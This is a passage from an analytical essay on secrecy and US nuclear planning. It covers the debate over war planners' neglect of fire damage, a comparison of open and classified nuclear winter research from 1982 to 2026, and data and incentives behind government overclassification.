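The physicist Peter Zimmerman attacked the book in *Physics Today* (Zimmerman 2005, *Whole World on Fire*). He argued that specialists had long known about fire and that Hans Bethe had described it in *Scientific American* in 1950. He wrote that planners had no reliable way to calculate fire damage until the 1980s, and that every weapon was precious until the 1970s, so they had to use each as effectively as possible. He accused Eden of mistaking ordinary bureaucratic inertia for a conspiracy.

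Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that she had argued vigorously against the idea that organizational interests explained why planners left out fire. Lewis and Brode, who had worked on nuclear weapons effects for decades, also denied any conspiracy. Zimmerman then partly withdrew the charge and apologized for misstating the size and height of her imagined explosion.

Zimmerman still thought Eden's comparison understated blast damage. He calculated that a 300-kiloton weapon would have to explode at about 5,000 feet to match the Hiroshima explosion. A burst at 1,500 feet does less blast damage to ordinary buildings across a city, which makes fire look more important. Brode defended the lower height because it would put enormous pressure on the Pentagon and its underground floors. Zimmerman's point casts doubt on the ratio of fire damage to blast damage in this example, but it does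 not show that the fire would be small. He agreed that the main effect of very large weapons is to start fires over a wide area.

The two sides disagreed less about physics than about why no method existed before the 1980s. Zimmerman blames the shortage of suitable tests, which worsened when the 1963 treaty ended testing in the atmosphere. Brode told Eden that planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958, and he believes early targeting might have been different if researchers had studied fire as much as blast. Even Zimmerman accepts that the agencies failed to change after they had good new information, so his explanation works better for 1961 than for the early 1990s.

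Planners may also have left out fire because they could not rely on it to destroy targets. A planner who must be 90 per cent sure of destroying a target may sensibly ignore an effect that might fail on a wet day. Fire also does little against a buried missile silo. But this caution does not justify leaving fire out of casualty estimates, because omitting an uncertain cause of death makes them too low.

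### What secrecy added

The blast frame grew out of a bombing doctrine older than the atomic bomb, not out of secrecy. Planners also did not ignore fire to avoid alarming the public. Eden looked for that motive and found no sign that planners feared their calculations would become public. The government even urged households to practise "fireproof housekeeping" in case of nuclear attack. Gates and Kistiakowsky had access to the plan and objected to it, but still failed to change it.

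Much of the science was also open. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of Brode's papers, lists unclassified reports from meetings of civil defence fire researchers in 1967 and 1970. It also lists a 1964 study of nuclear fire that the government declassified only in 2003. Outsiders could therefore study how cities burn, but they could not easily find out that the war plan left fire out, or why. The joint staff's 1961 study is public only with huge deletions, so few outsiders could have challenged its claim about Nagasaki at the time. Both of the main challengers had worked inside the system, Brode as a government contractor and Postol as an adviser to the head of the navy.

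Secrecy also hindered officials. In 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles doubted that large nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union would cause tremendous loss of life. His assistant Gerard Smith could not correct him on the spot because others in the room lacked clearance for atomic information. Smith briefed him later, but described the destruction only in terms of blast. Access to secret information could not correct this omission, because the information itself left out fire. If the government had published its casualty estimates in 1961, the public would have received figures with the same omission.

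Secrecy probably helped to preserve the error by keeping critics out, though planners who never saw their predictions tested might have kept it anyway. Zimmerman pointed out that the civilian failures in Eden's book, such as the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, led to quick corrections, while nuclear planners did not change for five decades, as Bok's argument would predict. But the bridge's designers could see from its collapse that they were wrong, whereas the planners' methods have never been tested in a nuclear war. Bakich, in a review of *Whole World on Fire*, notes that organizations are especially slow to change when failing to do so causes them no immediate or substantial harm. Comparing the United States with other nuclear powers might help to separate the effect of secrecy from that of untested predictions, but Eden could not establish how British or Russian planners treated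 fire.

### Current practice

Burr reports that the Pentagon seemed to take more interest in fire in the late 1990s, but that the details are classified. Brode wrote an unclassified guide to nuclear fire for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2000 and presented a review of fire damage at a workshop in 2004. In 2006, Eden wrote that the people who wanted fire in the war plans had lost and that this had not changed. Ellsberg made the same claim in 2017, but he relied on her 2004 book.

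In *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War*, Eden (2020) writes that planners still assign warheads to reach a required probability of damage, as they did for the first SIOP. They test the plan in simulations and adjust it if it falls short. The formulas do not count civilian deaths, because killing civilians is not an objective of the plan. The procedure would be the same whether "damage" meant blast alone or both blast and fire, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether current plans include fire.

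## Nuclear winter: open and classified science compared

War planners who did not account for fire had no reason to study the effects of its smoke. In 1982 and 1983, nearly four decades after the first atomic bomb, civilian scientists proposed that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight over much of the Northern Hemisphere and cool the land for months. This "nuclear winter", as they called it, could starve people in countries that had taken no part in the war. A weapons laboratory studied the same problem at about the same time, so historians can compare what researchers inside and outside the secret system knew.

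### From burning fuel to failed harvests

How much burns after a nuclear explosion depends on the buildings, vehicles and vegetation within range, on the weather, and on whether separate fires merge into a firestorm.

Some of the burned material rises as smoke, which includes black carbon, the dark particles that absorb sunlight. Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983), in *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, an internal report from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, described how an outside group had estimated the smoke from city fires in a 10,000-megaton war. The group assumed that fires would cover 680,000 square kilometres, each holding 30,000 tonnes of fuel, and that half the fuel would burn. Five per cent of the burned material would become smoke, and a quarter of that would wash out close to the fires:

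680,000 × 30,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.75 ≈ 380 million tonnes

The group estimated a total of about 350 million tonnes of smoke. Tarter and colleagues thought that cities might hold half as much fuel as the group assumed, and that the share turning into smoke might be as little as a tenth of the group's figure. Together these changes would reduce the total to about 19 million tonnes. But Tarter and colleagues also saw reasons the effect could be larger, for instance if more of the fuel burned.

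How long the smoke lasts depends on the height it reaches. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain usually removes it within days or weeks. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay there for years. Black carbon in the smoke can keep rising after it leaves the fire, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it.

Smoke dims direct sunlight exponentially. If its optical depth (a measure of how much light it blocks) is τ, a fraction e^(−τ) of the direct light from an overhead sun gets through. For the outside group's smoke, Tarter and colleagues gave an average optical depth of about 3.5 after a week, which lets through 3 per cent. Doubling the smoke would cut this to 0.1 per cent, but the ground would already be dark at 3 per cent. An extra million tonnes of smoke therefore makes the most difference when the sky is still fairly clear.

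Without sunlight, land cools within days, but the oceans cool much more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Crops then face cold, dim light and drought at once. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) mentions a simulation in which a war between India and Pakistan significantly reduced rice harvests in China for a decade.

### What the earlier studies covered

American officials asked about the environment after a nuclear war long before 1982. The Atomic Energy Commission planned a broad investigation in *The TAB Study of the Biological and Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1963), a draft marked Official Use Only. That marking restricted who could read it but was not one of the three classification levels. By January 1964, another long study of the postwar environment had a separate part on weather and climate.

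In April 1974 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the worldwide effects of nuclear war. The Academy reported in 1975, and the agency published a booklet for general readers, available from Atomic Archive as *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. The booklet covered dust and the loss of stratospheric ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light, but had no heading for smoke from fires.

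Eight years later, Tarter and colleagues reviewed the Academy's work and agreed with its estimate of lost ozone. But they thought it had underestimated average fallout in the Northern Hemisphere by a factor of five to ten, because it had scaled up results from 1960s weapons tests, which differed in size and location from the explosions in a war. They also noted that it had ignored any effect of fires beyond the area that burned.

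The booklet nevertheless contained an idea that later became central to the debate on nuclear winter. Fred Iklé, the agency's director, wrote in the foreword that a country launching a massive attack might suffer serious harm "even without a nuclear response". The United States government thus told the public in 1975 that a successful first strike could be self-defeating. The warning was right, but the government based it on something other than smoke, whose effect no one calculated until years later.

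### The discovery of the smoke problem

The calculation came from Paul Crutzen and John Birks, two atmospheric chemists whom the journal *Ambio* had invited to contribute to a Swedish project on nuclear war. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), they assumed in their 1982 article that forests and other wild land would burn for two months. The fires would spread 200 to 400 million tonnes of particles over half the Northern Hemisphere and weaken summer noon sunlight by a factor of 2 to 150. Crutzen and Birks did not estimate how cold it would get.

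Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, estimated how nuclear war would affect the climate, using models that scientists had developed to study volcanic eruptions. The five authors, who included the astronomer Carl Sagan, became known by their initials as TTAPS. They considered wars of between 100 and 25,000 megatons. In their main case, of 5,000 megatons, fires produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, roughly half from cities and suburbs and a third from wildfires. Temperatures in the interiors of northern continents fell to about −23°C. Reason's critical article *Nuclear Winter* (1985) objected that a paid publicity campaign had started before the paper appeared in *Science*.

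The Livermore scientists had seen the work earlier, because the group had been privately circulating a longer version for months. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a reposted article by the National Security Archive, reports that Crutzen and Birks had prompted the laboratory's own study. That study, dated 15 August 1983, assumed a 5,300-megaton war and about 150 million tonnes of smoke from cities, though the Livermore scientists thought the smoke figure could be wrong by a factor of five or more. They expected the smoke to block at least 90 per cent of visible light and cool continental land by 5 to 30°C. They described these results as in "qualitative accord" with those of TTAPS, but thought city firestorms were unlikely to carry smoke into the stratosphere.

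The Livermore report was unclassified, but its cover was marked to prohibit distribution or citation outside the laboratory without permission. Its main finding still got out quickly. Michael MacCracken, one of the project leaders, presented a preliminary estimate at a conference in Sicily that opened four days after the date on the report (MacCracken 1983, *Nuclear War*). The Department of Energy released the report itself four decades later, in response to a FOIA request. The department first removed the scientists' names on privacy grounds, then restored them when the Archive objected.

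Edward Teller, who had founded the Livermore laboratory and worked on nuclear weapons since the 1940s, had never thought of nuclear winter, and the TTAPS results surprised him. He looked for ways to refute or weaken them. But in an article for *Nature*, written with help from Livermore staff, he accepted that nobody had ruled out nuclear winter. If any secret study had found the effect earlier, Teller would have been among the people most likely to know about it.

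### What the government did with the finding

The National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, published its assessment in 1985. It estimated that a 6,500-megaton war would produce 180 million tonnes of smoke (20 to 650 million across its scenarios) and cooling of 10 to 20°C within a few weeks. The Livermore scientists had known since 1983 that the Council's study was under way. In December 1984 Joseph Knox, another leader of the Livermore study, sent colleagues the press release from the Academy's briefing while they waited for the full report. He commented in the covering memorandum (Knox 1984) that the report could have been better.

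Congress had told the secretary of defense to produce a public report on nuclear winter, with classified additions if he needed them. Caspar Weinberger delivered it in 1985. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) quotes its conclusion that the possible effects on climate "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war. Weinberger's department rejected the argument that fear of a ruined climate would itself deter the Soviet Union, so it saw no reason to relax its standards for deterrence.

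Officials took the danger more seriously in private than their public response might suggest. In February 1984 the Defense Nuclear Agency held a briefing on "atmospheric trauma" (National Security Archive, 2022). In a report for the same agency, a consultant doubted that plans to evacuate civilians would work in a nuclear winter and questioned the choice of targets. The Pentagon did not publish the report, which became public through the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, September 1985). A spokesman for the civil defence agency admitted to the newspaper that his agency had not studied the long-range implications. In 1988 an interagency study projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution (National Security Archive, 2022).

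Some of the secret work concerned what the Soviet government believed about nuclear winter rather than its effects on the climate. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, an American assessment published by The Black Vault, drew on analysts' questioning of a Soviet scientist who had defected. The analysts understood the Soviet research fairly well but could not tell whether Soviet leaders privately feared its results. Secrecy about the defector was easy to justify and did not keep any important fact about the climate from Americans.

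The finding did bring money for research. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which had also financed Harold Brode's work on fire, paid the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation for a series of smoke studies. One concluded that live vegetation would add little to the smoke from an attack on American missile fields. In 1986 *Nuclear Winter*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, called the theory plausible and described a new programme linking the government's laboratories. It criticized the lack of information on fire and smoke, and found no consensus that policy should change. The war plans are still secret, so outsiders cannot check whether planners later shifted targets away from cities because of smoke.

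Scouras and colleagues, who work at a Johns Hopkins University defence research laboratory, attribute the later loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War. They also cite unresolved science, the mixing of science and politics, and the lack of a practical remedy. A government that accepted the theory would have had to cut its arsenal drastically or stop targeting anything near a city, and neither was attractive while the other side kept its weapons.

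### The dispute since 2007

In 2007 Alan Robock, Brian Toon and several colleagues applied newer climate models to a much smaller war. In their scenario, India and Pakistan each suffered 50 explosions of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, in their most crowded cities, and each explosion burned 13 square kilometres. The researchers calculated the fuel from the population, at 11 tonnes per person, so by their estimate the same attack would produce 1.2 million tonnes of soot in the United States and 5.2 million in China.

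In a later simulation, five million tonnes of black carbon in the upper troposphere cooled the world by an average of 1.25°C and reduced rainfall by about a tenth. The effects lasted roughly ten years, whereas TTAPS had predicted only a few weeks of thick smoke from a war with thousands of times the explosive power. In TTAPS, only about 5 per cent of the smoke went directly into the stratosphere, but in the later simulation sunlight heated the soot and lifted it there.

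Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, simulated a comparable war in 2018. They modelled the spread of the fire instead of assuming how much soot would rise, and took their fuel data from an American suburb. Most of the black carbon stayed below 12 kilometres, roughly the top of weather systems, and only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes went higher. The simulated climate showed no statistically significant change. When they instead placed five million tonnes directly in the stratosphere, surface temperature fell by as much as 2°C.

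The second experiment shows that the two groups disagree about how much soot reaches high altitude. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, but when given the same five million tonnes there, both groups' climate models produced substantial global cooling. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that a suburb with little fuel was a poor substitute for a dense South Asian city and was unlikely to produce a firestorm.

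Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore took an intermediate position in 2020. In their simulations, how high the smoke rose depended on how much fuel was available. Smoke from 100 simultaneous firestorms blocked sunlight for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier models.

| Study | What determines the soot at high altitude | Soot at high altitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robock, Toon and colleagues, 2007 | Fuel estimated from population; soot placed in the upper troposphere | 5 million tonnes | 1.25°C cooling; effects last about 10 years |
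| Los Alamos, 2018, fire model | Fuel from an American suburb; modelled fire and plume | 0.20–0.24 million tonnes | No significant change |
| Los Alamos, 2018, comparison run | Soot placed directly in the stratosphere | 5 million tonnes | Up to 2°C cooling |
| Livermore, 2020 | Modelled plume, with different amounts of fuel | Varies with the fuel | About 4 years of reduced sunlight if firestorms form |

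Estimates of famine also depend on how smoke rises. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Lili Xia and colleagues combined climate simulations with models of crops and fisheries, and concluded that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. For the first estimate, they assumed many times more soot than the 2007 study did, because they allowed for more and larger weapons. For both, they assumed that countries stop trading food. If the Los Alamos team is right about how smoke rises, the soot estimates in such scenarios are much too high, and the death estimates are therefore too high as well.

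Ross, a historian who clearly sides with the university scientists, observes that the dispute mostly divides universities and civilian agencies from the weapons laboratories. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in a nuclear strategy that the theory undermines, and that they do not collaborate with their critics, who learn of their work from conferences and publications. The laboratories do have that interest, but it does not predict their results very well. Livermore's internal study in 1983 broadly supported TTAPS, and its 2020 study still found years of reduced sunlight in some cases. More cooperation would still help, because an experiment designed by both groups could test the assumptions about fuel that divide them.

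### The 2025 review, the UN panel and the classified inputs

Congress ordered an independent review in its defence legislation for 2021. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid the National Academies to carry it out. The review panel's 15 members included Katherine Lundquist, who co-wrote the 2020 Livermore study, and Nicole Lovenduski, who had published with Toon and Robock.

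The National Academies committee reported in June 2025 without running any simulations. It proposed that future researchers model four wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one nuclear explosions. It criticized older studies for assuming that countries would use their entire arsenals, since it considered about half more likely. The committee found that the largest physical uncertainties concern fire and its emissions. Researchers know little, for example, about the fuel in modern cities or how collapsed buildings burn. The committee recommended that several groups run their models on identical inputs, as climate scientists do for global warming. The Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that committee members at the launch urged researchers to focus more on the "realm of possible outcomes" and less on extreme cases.

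The first phase of the review was classified. Only committee members with clearances examined how modellers estimate the particles that explosions and fires put into the air, which is the step on which the open studies disagree most. This phase was to produce a classified report and a public summary that gave ranges of values but left out the particular war scenarios. Targets, the number of weapons aimed at each and the height at which they explode all affect how much burns, and a government can fairly argue that an enemy would use such details. That argument is much weaker for fuel per square kilometre and the behaviour of smoke, which are ordinary facts of nature and engineering.

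The classified files are unlikely to contain a decisive study. In a 2023 passage quoted by Energy Skeptic, an Academies committee on nuclear risk wrote that, to its knowledge, the government had not extensively studied the effects of the soot. Scouras and colleagues also knew of no significant classified studies, though they had not searched for any.

The United Nations is preparing a separate assessment, its first of this kind since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war from the local to the planetary scale, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. UNA-UK counted 144 countries in favour. France, Russia and Britain voted against, the United States abstained and China supported the panel, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The 21 members include Manvendra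 Dubey of Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. Los Alamos is one of the laboratories that Ross criticizes. The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). It scheduled a session in Geneva for September and is due to report in 2027.

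### Why the discovery came so late

The delay is weaker evidence against secrecy than it first appears. Government scientists had studied nuclear weapons for decades when two outsiders, Crutzen and Birks, found a possible global catastrophe soon after the journal *Ambio* asked them to write about the subject. But if officials had been hiding the effect, some secret study should predate the open ones, and the known work appeared in *Ambio* before the weapons laboratory took it up. Crutzen and Birks also did not need a secret target list, because they could assume a war of a given size and calculate what its smoke would do.

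Immature climate models explain part of the delay. TTAPS depended on recent work on volcanoes, and the Livermore team admitted that it had no computer model that could show how smoke would alter the winds and rain that remove it. Reliable estimates of cooling were therefore hard to make before the 1980s. Yet Crutzen and Birks showed, without estimating any temperatures, that smoke could darken the sky. Someone could have made a rough version of their calculation much earlier by multiplying together the area burned, the fuel per unit of area, the share of that fuel that becomes smoke, and the light absorbed per unit of smoke.

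The neglect of fire better explains that missed opportunity. The Academy's 1975 study is the strongest evidence, because the committee was studying worldwide effects and could model changes in ozone, yet it left out the smoke. War planners had overlooked fire because their methods measured blast, but that does not directly explain why the committee overlooked it too. Both groups may have inherited a list of weapons effects that classed fire as local damage.

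Secrecy may have helped to keep that list short. If the government had published its casualty estimates and methods in the 1960s, a chemist or a forester might have noticed that they left out fires, and then asked about the smoke. No document shows that this would have happened, and much of the research on burning cities was already public. Publishing the nuclear winter findings also changed less than a critic of secrecy might expect. It led to congressional hearings, new research and years of public argument, but the Pentagon announced that its policy of deterrence would stay the same.

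## Counting secrets: overclassification and the size of the classified record

The war plans and casualty estimates of the Cold War were a tiny part of what the United States kept secret. The best source on the total is the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a unit of the National Archives that supervises the classification system for the president. ISOO has issued reports since 1979, and for almost four decades it published a yearly count of classification decisions. It stopped after the count for 2017, and no one has produced a replacement.

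### What the government counted

Agencies reported their totals on the National Archives' *Standard Form 311* (2016). They entered original decisions (new secrets) by classification level and duration, and derivative decisions (existing secrets carried into new material) separately. The figures below come from ISOO's annual reports, as relayed by the Federation of American Scientists (2016), the Federation of American Scientists (2017), infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016) and beSpacific's *ISOO 2016 Annual Report to the President*. The derivative figure for 2014 is calculated from the 32 per cent fall that ISOO reported the following year.

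| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 258,633 | Not given |
| 2014 | 46,800 | About 77.6 million |
| 2015 | 53,425 | 52,778,354 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55,206,368 |
| 2017 | More than in 2016 | Fewer than in 2016 |
| From 2018 | Not collected | Not collected |

Officials made at least 100,000 original decisions every year from 1980 to 2012. The lower figures since then may not mean that less was being classified. Suppose an official decides that the range of a certain missile is Secret and enters this in a classification guide. That counts as one original decision, but staff may apply it to thousands of documents over the next 25 years. An agency that writes a more thorough guide will make fewer original decisions afterwards but may still classify just as many documents.

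By contrast, the count of derivative decisions can overstate the number of new secrets. If ten people forward the same secret email, they may add ten decisions to the total without creating a new secret. In 2009 ISOO told agencies to include email and other electronic products, and the derivative count more than doubled in a year. Agencies also estimated many of their totals, although the figures look exact. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2016 that the State Department's inspector general had cast doubt on the department's numbers.

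The series is least informative about nuclear weapons. Restricted Data is classified automatically when it is created, so a new weapon design can add nothing to the count of original classification decisions.

### Why the count stopped

In September 2018 ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, suspended the forms for reporting classification decisions and costs. Bradley referred in *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (2018) to the need to modernize the system, a need his office had stressed in its last full report. That report put the yearly cost of classification at more than $18.39 billion, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018).

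The waiver covered one year, but the count of decisions has not resumed. Bradley's successor, Michael Thomas, explained why at a public discussion in November 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Overcoming a Culture of Secrecy* (2025). Asked about the number of documents and derivative decisions, he said "there's no way to collect them". He hopes that software that helps staff mark documents will one day count them too.

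ISOO again collects some cost data, but the results are odd. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) shows agencies' reported spending on security clearance investigations falling from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $714 million in 2022 and $300 million in 2023, then rising to $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting.

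The office of the director of national intelligence counted about 5.1 million people eligible for access to classified information in 2013 and 4.2 million in 2019. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that more than 60 per cent of the selected data used to oversee the clearance process in 2024 were not reliable enough, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026).

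ISOO can still report with some confidence how many officials may create new secrets. There were 4,128 in 2007, according to the National Coalition for History, and 1,661 in 2024. ISOO thinks many of the remaining officials don't need the power. At one agency, its inspectors found four officials who held it, none of whom had made a classification decision in nearly 15 years.

The inspectors visited five agencies in 2024 and found errors in 34 per cent of the 161 classified documents they read. This figure doesn't measure overclassification, because the most common error was a missing list of sources, and a document without one may still be properly classified. Four of the five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified, so the sample is also a poor guide to the Pentagon or the CIA. One of the five had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most were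 email replies and forwards.

### How much of it needs to be secret

The most quoted estimates of overclassification are officials' impressions. At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, who oversaw security policy at the Pentagon, accepted that about half of classified information might not need to be classified. The then director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) thought the share was higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under Reagan, thought that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets.

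These people knew the system well and had little to gain by criticizing it, but none had drawn a sample. Kean, for example, had read what his commission asked for, which was mostly about one subject. These people were also not all measuring the same thing, because a paper with one secret sentence and twenty harmless ones is overclassified under some definitions but not others.

McDaniel's estimate appears in the 1997 report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired. The commission's own explanation was that secrecy is a form of government regulation that controls what citizens may know rather than what they may do, and citizens can't object to a rule they don't know exists.

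Records of disputed cases are firmer evidence of overclassification than impressions are. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals from people whose requests to declassify a document have failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* reports that the panel ruled on 1,195 documents between May 1996 and about 2011. It declassified 24 per cent of them completely and 40 per cent in part, and upheld the agencies on 36 per cent. In 2024 it ruled on only 33 documents and released more material from 26 of them, or 79 per cent. As the Federation has pointed out, each reversal overruled one of the panel's own member agencies. This makes the record more damning than if outsiders had made the rulings.

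This does not mean that two-thirds of all secrets are unjustified, because the appellants are experts who choose appeals they expect to win. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that two people, the retired air force officer Allan Johnson and the historian William Burr of the National Security Archive, had filed 693 of the 1,195 appeals then pending (the match with the number of decided documents is a coincidence). The documents are also old. Secrecy may have been justified in 1961 but not today, so a reversal shows that a document stayed secret too long, not necessarily that classifying it was a mistake.

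The rates are quite different for other groups of documents. Government employees who challenged classifications from inside in 2017 won 8 per cent of the time, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). In 2006 ISOO audited a sample of records that agency reviewers, looking for secrets others had missed, had pulled from the open shelves of the National Archives. It judged that 24 per cent clearly should have stayed open and another 12 per cent were doubtful. Independent reviewers could settle the question by judging what share of a random sample of newly classified documents should be open, but nobody has published such a figure.

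Two academic projects have tried to work at a larger scale. The historian of science Peter Galison compared the secret literature with the open one in his 2004 essay "Removing Knowledge". He took the 33 million classification actions that agencies reported for 2001 and assumed ten pages for each:

33 million × 10 = 330 million pages

After subtracting declassified pages, he put the net growth at about 250 million. Harvard's libraries, among the largest in the world, added about 60 million pages in the same period, so he concluded that the classified world was growing roughly five times as fast. This comparison depends on the assumption of ten pages per classification action. If the typical action is a one-page email, agencies classified 33 million pages, about half of what Harvard added. Harvard also avoids buying the same book hundreds of times, whereas offices mark many copies and versions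 of the same secret, so the estimate is a better guide to the volume of paperwork than to the amount of hidden knowledge.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), by the Columbia University historian Matthew Connelly and three colleagues, describes algorithms trained on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s to predict which had been classified. The algorithms identified 90 per cent of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11 per cent of the others. When the researchers read the cables that the algorithms got wrong, they found both harmless messages that officials had classified and sensitive ones that they had not. The study cannot give a total for overclassification because its method detects only inconsistency. If every embassy classified the same harmless thing, the algorithm would learn to predict that it was classified, and no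 error would appear.

### The incentive to withhold

Officials may lose their careers for releasing something harmful, but will probably face no consequences for withholding something harmless. *Executive Order 13526* allows agencies to punish people who knowingly or negligently classify too much, but agencies hardly ever seem to do it.

In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer is deciding whether to declassify an old report. Publishing it would be worth $20,000 to the public. But there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would do $2 million of damage and that someone would trace the damage to the reviewer, who would then lose a job worth $500,000.

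- For the country, the expected harm is $2,000 and the benefit is $20,000, so release is worth $18,000.
- For the reviewer, the expected loss is $500 and the benefit is nothing, so it is better to withhold.

The reviewer would still withhold even if the public benefit were a hundred times larger. For punishment to change the decision, needless secrecy would have to cost the reviewer more than $500 on average. If auditors caught one case in fifty, each penalty would have to exceed $25,000.

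Suppose instead that the report described how to make a weapon, and the possible damage was $100 billion. The expected harm would be $100 million, and withholding the report would be right. But the reviewer would have made the same choice for the same $500. Because of this incentive, readers cannot tell from a "Secret" stamp whether the reviewer weighed a grave danger or avoided a small personal risk.

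Ezra Cohen, a former acting head of intelligence at the Pentagon, told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that new intelligence employees learn informally that everything should be classified. He said that under time pressure they mark a paper Secret and send it, and admitted having done so himself. Jane Harman, a former member of Congress, recalled a scare in Las Vegas over ricin, a plant poison, during which even the description of ricin was classified. Police officers can't look for a substance if nobody is allowed to describe it to them. Unredacted's *Public Interest Declassification Board Meets at LBJ Library* (2023) reports that Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, also thought that overclassification harmed both security and democracy.

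### When harmless facts combine

Defenders of caution reply that a reviewer who looks at one document cannot see what an adversary could learn from a hundred. If a government releases the total weight of its plutonium in one paper and the average amount per weapon in another, anyone can divide the first by the second to estimate how many weapons it could have, though neither figure reveals this alone. *Executive Order 13526* addresses this risk by letting officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new.

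Confirming what everyone suspects can also do harm. Thomas gave the example of the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. People wondered why American intelligence would not confirm what they thought they had seen on Twitter, and he answered that confirmation could expose how the agencies knew.

Computers make it easier to combine pieces of information. Jennifer Sims, a former intelligence official, mentioned an academic argument that adversaries could use AI on declassified papers to work out what reviewers had deleted. She thought the argument was mistaken and should not slow the use of AI in declassification. She said there were many ways around the problem, such as putting deletions in brackets, but did not explain how they would work.

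The argument that facts can reveal more together than separately is sound, but it could justify classifying anything, because any fact might combine with some other fact. It is convincing when an official can identify the other facts and what the combination would reveal. The same argument applies to what the public loses through secrecy, since a voter who cannot see the targets, casualty estimates or assumptions of a war plan also cannot see what they would reveal together.

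### Nuclear records and the question of importance

Most secrets concern informants, negotiating positions, equipment and a great deal of routine business rather than human survival. If officials halved the total of 55 million classification decisions by no longer marking email replies, public debate about nuclear war would be no better or worse. The estimate of deaths in the 1961 war plan took up a few lines in one report. The records that reformers most want opened are often short too. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government on declassification, gave priority in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) to a 7,000-word summary of the warnings that presidents received before September 2001 and to 17 interview transcripts. Both were still secret, against the wishes of the commission that produced them.

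The volume of classified records matters indirectly, because important papers wait in the same queue as trivial ones. By LLRX's count, the air force and the office of the secretary of defense, which created many of the nuclear war records, accounted for a third of the appeals pending in 2024. LLRX doubts that such disputes concern details that only specialists care about, because few people would spend a decade on an appeal unless they thought the document historically significant.

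Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's Openness Initiative of 1993 to 1997 is the best test of what happens when officials open nuclear files in bulk. She released the list of American tests and their explosive yields, the sizes of the plutonium and highly enriched uranium stocks, and most of the secret research on using lasers and similar devices to produce fusion. She also ordered a year-long review of what the department needed to classify. Steven Aftergood, who watched the initiative closely, observes in Secrecy News that environmentalists wanted facts about pollution, arms controllers wanted stockpile figures, and historians wanted other things. For much of the remaining technical data, either nobody was interested or everybody agreed that it should stay secret.

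O'Leary was attacked for her disclosures, as the worked example predicts. After she announced the first releases on 7 December, a *Washington Times* columnist called them the most devastating attack on American national security since Pearl Harbor. She made two more rounds of disclosures anyway. Aftergood concludes that who is put in charge matters more than how the rules are worded. He also concedes that facts like the ones she released now seem to have less influence on politics than ever, which is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone will revive a debate.

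In 1998 Congress told the Energy Department to search records that other agencies had declassified for nuclear data released by mistake. The National Security Archive reported in 2006 that the department had surveyed more than 200 million pages at a cost of $22 million and withdrawn 6,640 of them, or about one page in 30,000. Most of the withdrawn pages held Formerly Restricted Data, such as where weapons were stored, rather than weapon designs. Reviewers also began to black out the numbers of Minuteman and Titan missiles in old documents, although Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had given those numbers to Congress in public in 1971. The low rate of withdrawals suggests that earlier reviewers had released very little by accident. A few of the withdrawn pages may have contained dangerous information, but outsiders cannot check.

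### What reformers have tried

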